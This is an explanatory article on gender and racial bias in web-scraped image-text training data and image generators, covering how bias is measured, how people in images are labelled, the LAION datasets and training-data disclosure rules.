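# Dataset bias and representational imbalance in image-text models, and how it is detected

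## Image-text models and what bias means in them

Image-text models are machine-learning systems that learn from pictures and words together. Some match pictures to captions, some generate pictures from written prompts, and some answer questions about pictures. They are trained on hundreds of millions to billions of captioned pictures, mostly from the web, where people, places and occupations appear neither equally often nor in proportion to their real numbers. A model can reproduce this imbalance in its output, and researchers call the result bias. The word covers several different measurements, and much of the disagreement over how biased a model is comes from comparing it with different standards.

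### From web page to image-text pair

Image-text models are trained on pairs, each consisting of a picture and the text found with it. The HTML image tag that places a picture on a web page may include alt-text, a description that is shown if the picture fails to load and that screen readers read aloud to people who cannot see it. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they collected billions of image-text pairs for the public dataset of that name. Their program searched Common Crawl, an archive of the web, and kept every image tag that had alt-text. It then classified the text by language, downloaded the pictures, and discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data.

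People rarely write alt-text to train models. It may be a product name or a string of keywords for search engines, and it mentions whatever the writer thought worth mentioning. This selectivity complicates bias measurement, as the engineer example below shows.

### How CLIP learns

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns to match pictures with their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from public internet sources (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and took at most 20,000 pairs for each. The cap evens out topics to some degree but doesn't control who appears within a topic, so 20,000 pictures of nurses could still all show women.

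CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so cosine similarity can compare a picture directly with a sentence. It is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training goes batch by batch. A batch of N pairs allows N × N ways of putting an image with a text, of which N are real and N² − N are wrong. Training pulls the real pairs together, raising their cosine similarity, and pushes the wrong ones apart. This is contrastive training. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image had one right caption among 32,767 wrong ones. For image *i* the quantity to be made small is

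$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of image *i* and text *j*, and τ, which CLIP also learns, sets how sharply the formula separates near matches. A mirror-image formula does the same for each text against all the images, and training minimises the average of the two.

The formula doesn't specify which features of a picture the model should use to match it to its caption. If most pictures captioned "nurse" show women, then looking like a woman helps distinguish the nurse caption from the other 32,767 in the batch, and the model is likely to learn that association. This can later affect its classifications when someone uses CLIP as a classifier by embedding a few candidate descriptions ("a photo of a doctor", "a photo of a nurse") and picking the one closest to a new picture.

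### How a generator makes an image

An image generator is usually a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. In the version that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, developed, one network first compresses each training picture into a smaller grid of numbers. The training program adds random noise to the grid, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that the picture vanishes. A second network then receives the noisy grid and the caption, and has to estimate the noise. Training minimises

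$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\right]$$

that is, the average squared difference between the true noise ε and the network's estimate, given the noisy grid $z_t$, the noise level *t* and the encoded caption *c*. The caption enters through cross-attention, a mechanism by which each region of the picture draws on the words that bear on it.

*What the DAAM* (2022) outlines how an image-text model generates a picture from a prompt. The program starts from pure noise and takes in the prompt. At each of tens or hundreds of steps, it estimates the noise and removes some of it. A decoder then expands the result into a full picture. The guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt steers each step.

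The prompt "A photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't specify gender, but a realistic face will usually look like a man's or a woman's. The result can change with the starting noise, so researchers measuring bias run the same prompt many times and count how often each gender appears. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) generated 500 images for every combination of occupation and prompt.

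Some image generators do not work by denoising. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning that it produces its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company built image generation into that model. Counting people in the outputs works just as well for such a generator, but methods that inspect the denoising steps do not apply.

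### How a model answers questions about an image

A large vision-language model (LVLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. LLaVA, an openly available LVLM, has one of the simplest designs. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced it, connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model, Vicuna, with a single trainable matrix. The encoder turns the image into a grid of features, the matrix converts them into the format of word embeddings, and the language model processes the resulting "visual tokens" along with the question.

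*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, CLIP's encoder and the language model stay fixed, and only the piece connecting them learns, from pictures with captions. In the second, the encoder still stays fixed, while the connecting piece and at least part of the language model learn from instructions about pictures paired with responses, many of which GPT-4 wrote. The language model receives the picture only as CLIP features, and it adds associations from the text it was trained on.

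### The places where CLIP recurs

CLIP is used at nearly every stage of these systems, including stages unrelated to matching captions for a user. Dataset builders use it to filter image-text pairs. Schuhmann and colleagues dropped every English pair whose image and text had a cosine similarity below 0.28 and applied a slightly lower cut-off to other languages, removing around 90% of some 50 billion pairs in total. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes the same step in DataComp, another public dataset project. The LAION team also used a simple model on top of CLIP to select attractive pictures, and that subset was used to train Stable Diffusion, a widely studied open generator.

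Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, though some other generators use T5, a text-only encoder. Researchers also use CLIP to evaluate generated images. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers, several of which use CLIP to label the gender or skin tone of generated people. Others use it to score how well an image fits its prompt, which is similar to how reward models score images for quality or human preference.

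Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP to label gender in images from Stable Diffusion, which itself uses CLIP's text encoder, so their method is circular. They respond that CLIP's gender labels agree with human annotators' and are more than 95% accurate across racial categories on FairFace, a dataset of labelled faces. This is a fair defence of the labelling, but it doesn't show how much of the skew in the images came through the text encoder. They concede that they cannot tell, because OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data.

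### Three kinds of bias

*Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) distinguishes representational, stereotypical and intersectional bias. A hypothetical collection of 1,000 photographs of people at work illustrates the differences. Gender here means perceived gender, the category a viewer or classifier assigns from appearance, which may differ from how the person identifies.

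| Occupation | Perceived women | Perceived men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 80 | 320 | 20% |
| Nurse | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Lawyer | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| All | 400 | 600 | 40% |

Representational imbalance is a difference in group totals, such as the 400 women and 600 men in this collection. A stereotypical association is a link between a group and a role, trait or setting that is stronger than the group's overall share would predict. Women make up 40% of the collection, so one would expect 160 women among the 400 engineers and 80 among the 200 nurses. Instead, 80 of the engineers and 160 of the nurses are women. Men outnumber women among the lawyers too, but in the same proportion as in the whole collection, so there is no stereotypical association between men and law. A collection can also have stereotypical associations without representational imbalance, for example if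 it has 500 women and 500 men but every nurse is a woman and every engineer is a man.

Intersectional bias affects a combination of attributes and does not show in either attribute alone. Suppose a collection shows 1,000 people, of whom 400 are women and 200 look older than fifty. If age and gender were unrelated, 80 of the 200 older people would be women. If only 20 are, women still make up 40% of the collection and older people 20%, so an audit that counts gender and age separately misses the shortage of older women. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found this kind of pattern in LAION-5B, with younger women and older men over-represented.

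They measure both kinds of link with Ducher's Z, which is the difference between the observed share of a combination and the share expected if the two attributes were independent, divided by the largest difference that the totals allow. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no link. In the invented collection, Z is −0.5 for women and engineering, about 0.67 for women and nursing, and −0.75 for women and age over fifty.

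### Three yardsticks

A group's share of the images can only be too high or too low relative to some reference. In practice, studies compare it with an equal share for every group, real-world statistics, or the model's own training data. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) use "bias" for the measured disparity and "fairness" for the norm, and criticize researchers for conflating the two.

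The measured bias of an image generator depends on the baseline used for comparison. About 10% of the engineers that Stable Diffusion generated for Seshadri and colleagues looked female, which is 40 percentage points below an equal split. It is also about half the share of women in US architecture and engineering jobs, which was 19.3% in 2025 according to a table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employed people by detailed occupation*. But the prompt specified only "engineer", and women's share varies by field. Women were 21.8% of civil engineers, 11.2% of mechanical engineers and 10.1% of electrical and electronics engineers, and the generator's output almost exactly matches the last of these figures.

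The measured bias also depends on which training captions the model is compared with. Among training pictures whose captions mention an engineer, 25% of the people look female, 15 points more than in the model's output. However, many of those captions specify gender, and the prompt did not. Among the captions that don't specify gender, the share is 10%, the same as in the model's output, so by this measure there is no bias.

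The moral argument for equal shares is that a target of 50% for each of two groups does not treat an existing inequality as the standard. The practical argument is that the target needs no outside data, so it applies to "a happy person" as easily as to "a plumber". Wan and colleagues found that most studies that classify the people in generated images compare their results with equal shares. The target is harder to set for more groups because it depends on how the groups are defined. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use a balanced baseline of 16% for race because they sort faces into six categories. They had merged two Asian categories; with seven categories, the baseline would have been 14%.

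Real-world statistics are a suitable benchmark for a different concern, that images shape people's beliefs about the world. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how groups are distributed. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) reports that OpenAI's generator DALL-E 2 came within 5 percentage points of women's share in US labour statistics for only 8 of 43 occupations, and Stable Diffusion for 7. The correlation between generated and real shares was still 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion, so both put the occupations in roughly the right order while getting most of the shares wrong. *MineTheGap* (2025) uses the labour figures only to check whether an automatic bias score correctly ranks professions by how one-sided they are, which relies less on the statistics than treating them as a target does.

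One objection to using labour statistics as a target is that the workforce is partly a product of discrimination. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) makes this point about its own benchmark, the US labour figures. If prejudice keeps women out of engineering, a generator that shows equally few women as engineers still matches the benchmark.

Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, applied both of these standards to commercial generators. The prompts covered 25 stereotypically male professions, 25 stereotypically female ones and 25 with no strong association. Contreras, who works at the company that makes the testing tool, concludes that the generators amplify occupational stereotypes relative to labour data. The figures support this for the male professions but not for the female ones. Men appeared in 93.0% of images for the male professions,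 compared with 81.1% of the US workforce in those jobs. For the neutral professions, the shares were 68.3% and 49.8%. For the female professions, they were 22.5% and 17.0%, so the images were slightly less stereotyped than the workforce. A general tilt toward men describes these results better than an exaggeration of stereotypes in both directions. The labour figures are also less reliable than they look, because Contreras had four language models look them up and took the median.

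Contreras uses "amplify" for a gap between a model's output and the workforce, while Seshadri and colleagues use it for a gap between the output and the training data. They note that the two comparisons "answer fundamentally different questions". Comparing output with training data separates the bias a model adds from the bias it inherits, a distinction needed to decide whether to repair the data or the training. But a model that faithfully copies a badly skewed dataset does not amplify bias by this measure, and Seshadri and colleagues grant that even such copying may be undesirable.

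Measuring bias against the training data also requires access to that data. Researchers can search the LAION pairs used to train Stable Diffusion, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes the model's training sources only in general terms, such as publicly available information on the internet. Outsiders auditing a closed generator can compare its output only with equal shares or real-world statistics.

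## How people in images are labelled by gender, race and skin tone

Web images and generated images rarely come with information about the gender, race or skin tone of the people shown. To measure what share of the engineers in a collection look female, for example, a person or a program has to label each image. Errors in these labels carry over into the measured bias.

### From picture to label

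In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled almost 200 million human figures in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. To find the figures, they used YOLO11, a detector that draws a box around each person it recognises and gives the box a confidence score. They set a low minimum score of 0.25 because later steps can discard false detections but cannot recover missed people. An annotator checked 200 images and judged the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. Another 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had a person without a box.

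A detector that misses people from one group more often than another skews every later count. Girrbach and colleagues therefore tested YOLO11 on two datasets with human labels. YOLO11 detected men and people labelled White slightly more reliably in Phase, and women and people with darker skin slightly more reliably in *FACET* (2023). The researchers concluded that the differences came from the datasets.

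The next step removes people too small to label. To set the limit, Girrbach and colleagues took 1,286 images with human gender labels, shrank them in stages and had an LVLM label each version. The model matched the human label 90% of the time at 30 pixels on the shorter side, and less often below that. Dropping boxes smaller than this removed roughly a quarter of the detections, mostly people in the background. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues detected faces instead of whole figures, so their method leaves out anyone facing away from the camera. They also dropped faces smaller than 48 × 48 pixels.

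Girrbach and colleagues then needed a classifier that could handle blurred, cut-off and crowded boxes. They had three LVLMs label 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear, and kept the boxes on which all three agreed, though two were sometimes enough for the rare "mixed" label. They fine-tuned SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, on 25,000 boxes per label and used the resulting classifier to label the whole dataset.

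For race and ethnicity, they first searched the alt-text for country names and related words, such as "India" for South Asian, and sampled a million boxes for each of seven categories. A box counted as an example only if all three LVLMs chose the category implied by the search word, which happened for 33.5% of the "Black" candidates and 2.7% of the "Latino" candidates.

On held-out images, the gender classifier matched the LVLMs' labels 97.2% of the time and the race classifier 87.4%, but nearly all the test images were ones on which the LVLMs had agreed. More than a quarter of the gender sample had been excluded because the LVLMs disagreed, and the selection was stricter for race. The race classifier matched the label on 91% of the Latino test images, one of its best results, but those images came from the 2.7% of candidates that were easiest to agree on. Human labels are a more independent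 test. The gender classifier matched 95% of them on Phase and 90% on FACET, where Girrbach and colleagues suspect that about a tenth of the human labels are wrong.

A simpler approach is to have a general-purpose model label every picture. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose exactly one of White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino and Other. This needs no training data, but the list has no option for pictures where the model cannot determine race.

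### What agreement with people shows

In the last step, two people labelled 648 of the LAION-400M images by hand, and Girrbach and colleagues compared the results using Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is very common. Two people who each call 90% of faces White, choosing the faces at random, still agree 82% of the time. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

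Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both labellers assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

On race, kappa averaged 0.638 between the humans and the classifier and was 0.654 between the two humans. If the eight labels (seven categories and "unclear") were equally common, these values would mean agreement on about 68% and 70% of the images, respectively. So the classifier disagrees with a person about as often as another person does. In *EquiSteer* (2026), two annotators labelled 600 generated images and also disagreed with each other on race roughly as often as either disagreed with the best automatic labeller.

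This doesn't make the classifier's totals as reliable as a person's. Annotators' disagreements can partly cancel out over many images, but a classifier's bias in one direction adds up over 200 million labels. Girrbach and colleagues found that their classifier labelled White people "unclear" more often than others, so the true White share is probably higher than their count suggests. Both people and the classifier had particular trouble separating East Asian from Southeast Asian faces, and White from Latino and Middle Eastern ones, so a combined count for East and Southeast Asian people is more reliable than either count alone.

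Gender was easier to label. The classifier and the annotators never confused male with female, but the classifier sometimes assigned a gender where the annotators chose "unclear". In some of these cases, it seems to have relied on the clothing of a person who was mostly hidden.

### When classifiers disagree

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues ran two ready-made classifiers on the same 79,902 faces from LAION-5B. FairFace, trained on the face dataset of that name, labelled 57% to 61% of the faces as men, depending on the part of the dataset. DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis library, labelled more than 70% as men. FairFace also labelled more faces as Middle Eastern and fewer as Asian than DeepFace did. The sampling error is at most about half a percentage point, so a larger sample would not close the gap.

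DeepFace has a published accuracy of 97.4% for gender and FairFace 94%, but these figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which tool is more accurate. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, tested both on generated portraits, taking the gender named in the prompt as the right answer. On plain portraits from Stable Diffusion 3.5, FairFace labelled 99.8% of the women and all the men correctly. DeepFace also labelled all the men correctly, but only 76.5% of the women.

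Even equal error rates distort a count when one group is much smaller. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show women and a classifier is right 95% of the time for both genders. It labels 95 of the women correctly, but also labels 45 of the 900 men as women. It therefore reports 140 women, or 14% instead of 10%. In general, if *p* is the true share of women, and $a_w$ and $a_m$ are the classifier's accuracies on women and men, the reported share is

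$$q = p\,a_w + (1-p)(1-a_m)$$

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, solve this for the true share:

$$p = \frac{q - (1-a_m)}{a_w + a_m - 1}$$

In the example, this gives (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 10%. Teo and colleagues tested the correction on Stable Diffusion portraits that people had labelled by hand. For the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", the hand labels showed that 18.6% of the portraits were of women. CLIP, with an average accuracy of 98.7%, classified 20.3% as women, and the correction brought this estimate to 18.7%. Errors of this size matter when researchers compare methods for reducing bias, because some published improvements, of 2.35% or less, are smaller than the measurement error Teo and colleagues found with the same kind of classifier.

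The formula may also explain the disagreement over LAION-5B. If DeepFace labels 30% of faces as women, and correctly labels women and men at the rates Doh and colleagues found, the true share of women is 0.30 / 0.765, or 39%. The other 61% are men, in line with the FairFace result. This is only a plausibility check, because web photographs differ from generated portraits.

The same check is useful for *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), which used DeepFace on 8,100 generated images and found 76.4% men. One author reviewed 50 of the images and agreed with DeepFace on 48. The paper acknowledges that this sample is small, but argues that only an implausibly large error could account for the result. At the error rates from Doh and colleagues, DeepFace would report 62% men in a perfectly balanced set, and a reported 76.4% would correspond to about 69%, which is still a majority.

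The correction works only if the accuracies come from images like those under study. Doh and colleagues found that accuracy can change drastically with what a picture shows. For prompts specifying an "unhappy" woman, DeepFace recognised 9.7% of the faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 as female. In a set with equal numbers of unhappy women and men, it would label about 95% of the faces as male, which an auditor could easily mistake for a stereotype in the images.

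DeepFace's error on women varies across emotions, which weakens a common defence of imperfect classifiers. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) argues that comparing two sets of generated faces is safer than comparing one set with world population figures, because a stable error affects both sets alike. The paper's main classifier, FairFace, is less affected by this problem. In tests by Doh and colleagues, its accuracy on women never fell below 88.7%.

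### Measuring skin tone

Some researchers measure skin tone instead of using racial categories. The main reason, given in *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023), is that racial boundaries differ between societies and are partly social, while a vision model has access only to appearance. Skin tone is visible in the picture and can vary continuously.

The Fitzpatrick scale, the older of the two main skin-tone scales, has six types. It was made to predict how skin reacts to the sun, and its first version covered only white people. Later versions still represent darker skin poorly. The middle types are also hard to tell apart. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) merged types III and IV because its three non-expert annotators so rarely agreed on them. The Monk scale, which Google developed with the sociologist Ellis Monk and released in 2022, has ten tones and covers dark skin better. In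 FACET, three annotators used the Monk scale to judge each person and could choose several tones, so the dataset records a spread of tones instead of a single value.

A program can also compute skin tone from the pixels, usually in the CIELAB colour space. CIELAB describes a colour by its lightness L\*, its position between green and red a\*, and its position between blue and yellow b\*. As *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) explains, its designers wanted distances between colours to approximate the differences people see. One common measure is the individual typology angle, which *True to Tone?* (2026) gives as

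$$\mathrm{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

A higher angle means lighter skin. For instance, when b\* is 15, a lightness of 70 gives an angle of 53° and a lightness of 45 gives −18°.

Skin tone is hard to measure from an image because pixel colour depends on the lighting as well as the skin. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, an audit of Gemini and GPT image models, Balestrio (2026) first evens out the contrast and then removes colour casts by treating the brightest background pixels as white. Many programs instead assume that a picture's average colour is grey, which would drain the colour from the skin in a portrait. A mask then excludes the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, and the program groups the remaining pixels by colour, averages the largest groups and picks the nearest tone on each skin-tone scale. The generators often gave women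 warm-toned makeup such as blush, which still made their measured skin tone darker and may account for part of the measured difference between women and men.

Skin tone labels are less objective than these calculations suggest. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) notes that the Monk scale's reference colours were defined under uncalibrated lighting. In an experiment with 165 people, Barrett and colleagues found that how much people agreed on skin tone depended on the order of the tones on the scale and the type of image, such as whether it showed a face. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) reports that photographers tended to judge the skin as it appeared in the picture, while some dermatologists tried to estimate the colour of skin that clothing had shielded from the sun.

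Skin tone can't replace race in every audit, and FACET warns against using it as a proxy. A generator that never shows East Asian people could still produce the full range of skin tones, and a skin-tone audit would miss their absence.

### The objection to labelling people

Some critics object to such labels even when they are accurate. *Large image datasets* (2020) argues that binary gender classifiers exclude and harm trans people, and that labelling people by their features risks reviving physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from the face. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) relays the argument that racial categories are unstable and have long served to stigmatise people. Using them, even to measure fairness, may make them seem natural and reproduce inequality.

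Girrbach and colleagues accept much of this. They say that their binary labels contribute to the erasure of non-binary people, and that labelling at this scale could turn passing human prejudices into an apparently objective standard. They reply that people and models treat others according to perceived race and gender whether or not the categories are sound, and that nobody can trace such a bias to the training data without labelling the data. They describe the labels as perceptions, analyse only groups, and grant access on request for research. Mucher and colleagues add the legal argument that classifying people to investigate unequal treatment differs from classifying them to hand out benefits. They point to courts in the United States, which accept tests for discrimination in housing and employment that classify people by race.

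The reply justifies measuring perceived categories, but an audit with only two gender labels still cannot show whether a generator ever depicts non-binary people. A third label would help little, because appearance doesn't reliably reveal a non-binary identity. In the FACET dataset, annotators used the non-binary label for fewer than 1% of people.

### Using CLIP to judge models built on CLIP

The circularity in Seshadri and colleagues' study can arise whenever researchers use CLIP to evaluate a generator that was built with it. Schuhmann and colleagues warn that filtering the training data with CLIP might already exacerbate its biases.

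Researchers can check CLIP's gender labels against human ones, as Teo and colleagues did. Its scores for how well an image matches a prompt are more troublesome, because the scores themselves can reflect stereotypes. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) found that CLIP scored images of male medical professionals higher than those of female ones for the prompt "doctor", and lower for "nurse". A generator that produced only male doctors and only female nurses would score over 5% higher than a balanced one.

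When a model is trained on one classifier's scores, the result can be checked with classifiers that were not used in training. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, used CLIP's scores to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 to show a wider range of perceived races. They then measured the result with CLIP, an LVLM and FairFace, on a scale where 1 means equal shares for five categories and 0 means that everyone falls into one. The score rose from 0.42 to 0.66 with CLIP, from 0.29 to 0.64 with the LVLM, and from 0.49 to 0.77 with FairFace. The three give different scores for the original model, but all show a large improvement, so the gain is not just an artifact of training on CLIP's scores.

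The LAION-400M labels pose a milder form of the same risk. Girrbach and colleagues use them to explain biases in CLIP, but the labels come from SigLIP, which, like CLIP, was trained on image-text pairs. If SigLIP labels a half-hidden figure in a hard hat as male because of the hat, the data will seem to link men with building sites more strongly than the clearly visible people do. CLIP may have learned the same shortcut, and the labels would then seem to predict its bias better than they should.

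## Who appears in the web-scraped training data

Most of what researchers know about the people in image-text training data comes from LAION-400M and LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2021 and 2022. Developers of commercial models rarely let outsiders search their data, so researchers use the LAION datasets as a stand-in.

### The LAION datasets

LAION built both datasets from the pictures and alt-text in Common Crawl, which archives about three billion web pages roughly every month. LAION-5B has 5.85 billion image-text pairs, of which 2.32 billion have English captions and 2.26 billion have captions in more than 100 other languages, according to Schuhmann and colleagues. The language detector could not identify the language of the remaining 1.27 billion captions, many of which are names of products or places.

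The datasets hold captions and links, so anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the original websites, where they gradually disappear. The copy of LAION-400M that Girrbach and colleagues labelled dates from September 2022 and has 376 million image-text pairs, about 91% of the original. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues later sampled about a million links from LAION-5B and retrieved only 46% of the pictures. If pictures of some groups disappear faster than pictures of others, the later sample no longer has the same mix of groups as the data older models were trained on.

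In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset the same day and did not release a replacement until August 2024. LAION (2024) puts the number of links in Thiel's report at 1,008. Using fingerprints of known abuse images from Thiel and two child-protection organisations, LAION found and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead. The replacement, Re-LAION-5B, has 5.5 billion pairs and comes in two versions. LAION also removed the pairs that its filters rated most likely to be sexual and unsafe, which were 1.1% of pairs for the milder version and 3.0% for the stricter one.

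Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used the milder version. The cleaning can't have changed their gender counts much. About 29% of the pictures in LAION-400M show a person large enough to label. If LAION-5B is similar, women's share would have fallen by only about two percentage points even if all the removed pictures showed women.

It is reasonable to treat LAION as representative of other web-scraped data. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, and Google used part of LAION-400M for its image generator Imagen. CLIP models that Schuhmann and colleagues trained on LAION-400M nearly matched the accuracy of OpenAI's. Girrbach and colleagues also ran their classifiers on CC12M, a separate web-scraped dataset of 12 million image-text pairs, and found a similar mix of people, though with a larger White share.

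But datasets that produce similarly accurate models can still contain different mixes of people. Al Sahili and colleagues, cited by Girrbach and colleagues, compared two CLIP models of the same size, each trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The one trained on LAION-400M had more gender bias, and OpenAI's had more racial bias. OpenAI's undisclosed data therefore probably differ from LAION's in who appears or how captions describe them. A company can also add licensed pictures and user uploads, which LAION lacks.

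### What developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The obligation took effect in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

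According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), one purpose of the summaries is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and prevent discrimination. The required form does little to help with this. Under the Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), a provider gives the number of training images only as one of three ranges, the highest being "more than 1 billion". It has to describe the demographics of the data as a whole only where such information is "readily available", relevant and practicable, so a provider that has never counted the women in its images can omit that figure.

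The template requires more detail about scraped data. Providers must describe the content they scraped, including its geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics, and list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. An auditor could sample pictures from those domains but would not know how much weight to give each one, because providers don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources.

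Compliance is uneven. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries that the lab found and 46 models for which it believes a summary is required but found none. Those 46 include Google's Imagen 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The lab also grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness. Among image generators, Bria's FIBO received an A+ for usefulness and Adobe Firefly a B+, while OpenAI's GPT Images 2.0, Meta's Muse Image and Midjourney each received a D+. The grades cover each summary as a whole, and much of the lab's concern is with copyright holders, so even a model with a high grade may have no published count of the people in its data.

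### Gender and race in LAION-400M

Using the labelling described in the previous section, Girrbach and colleagues obtained 199.9 million boxes, each around one detected person, in 107.5 million pictures. About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. The rest are unclear or contain people of both genders. Leaving those out, women make up about 45% of the people, a moderate imbalance. Only 17% of the pictures show both men and women. A caption describes a whole picture, so most captions go with people of one gender, which makes it easier for a model to link the caption's words to that gender.

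White people are the largest group by race or ethnicity, at about 28% of all boxes, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people each account for a small fraction. The classifier labelled more than half of all boxes "unclear", and among the boxes with a racial label, more than 56% are White.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found similar results for faces in LAION-5B. White people made up 50% to 60% of their sample, and FairFace classified 39% to 43% of the faces as women's. The two teams used different classifiers and parts of the web data, so an error in one classifier is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

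### Three ways to measure an association

Group totals don't show which topics each group appears with. To measure this, the two teams count how often a group and a topic occur together, then compare that with how often they would if the two were unrelated. They express the difference in three ways.

Relative change, written Δ, is the simplest. It compares a group's share of the pictures on a topic with its share of all pictures:

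$$\Delta = \frac{P(g \mid t)}{P(g)} - 1$$

Here *P(g)* is the group's overall share and *P(g | t)* is its share among pictures on topic *t*. A value of +100% means the share doubles, and −50% means it halves.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the same ratio:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(g,t) = \log \frac{P(g,t)}{P(g)\,P(t)}$$

where *P(g,t)* is the share of pictures that have both the group and the topic. PMI is 0 when the two are unrelated and positive when they occur together more often than that.

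The third measure is Ducher's Z, introduced earlier. For a positive association,

$$Z = \frac{P(g,t) - P(g)P(t)}{\min[P(g), P(t)] - P(g)P(t)}$$

For a negative one, the denominator is the largest possible shortfall.

Suppose that of 10,000 pictures, 5,300 show men, 300 show Middle Eastern people, and 100 have a crime word in the caption. If crime words were not associated with either group, we would expect 53 of those 100 pictures to show men and 3 to show Middle Eastern people. Suppose the actual numbers are 83 and 9.

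| Group | Expected | Observed | Relative change | PMI (natural log) | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 53 | 83 | +57% | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Middle Eastern people | 3 | 9 | +200% | 1.10 | 0.06 |

Relative change and PMI are much higher for Middle Eastern people, and Z is much higher for men. A group that starts at 53% cannot double its share, whereas a group that starts at 3% can grow more than thirtyfold. Z accounts for this limit by measuring the increase against the largest one possible. Men's share rises by 30 of a possible 47 percentage points, and Middle Eastern people's by only 6 of a possible 97. Relative change is more informative about how captions treat a small group. In this example, a picture of a Middle Eastern person is three times as likely as the average picture to have a crime word in its caption, though 97% of the pictures of Middle Eastern people have none.

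### Crime words and the tone of captions

Girrbach and colleagues searched the alt-text of LAION-400M for 63 crime-related words, such as "burglar", "terrorist", "fraud" and "arrest". They left out pictures with unclear or mixed labels and calculated the relative change for each remaining group.

| Group | Relative change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
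| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A person pictured with a crime word in the caption may be a suspect, but may also be a victim, a police officer, a lawyer or an actor. Some of the words, such as "battery", also have innocent meanings. The figures therefore measure how often a group appears near crime words, which is also what a contrastive model learns from. A few ambiguous words can't account for the result for men, because in a separate count of 59 crime words, all except "felony" appeared more with men than with women. There is no similar word-by-word check for the racial figures.

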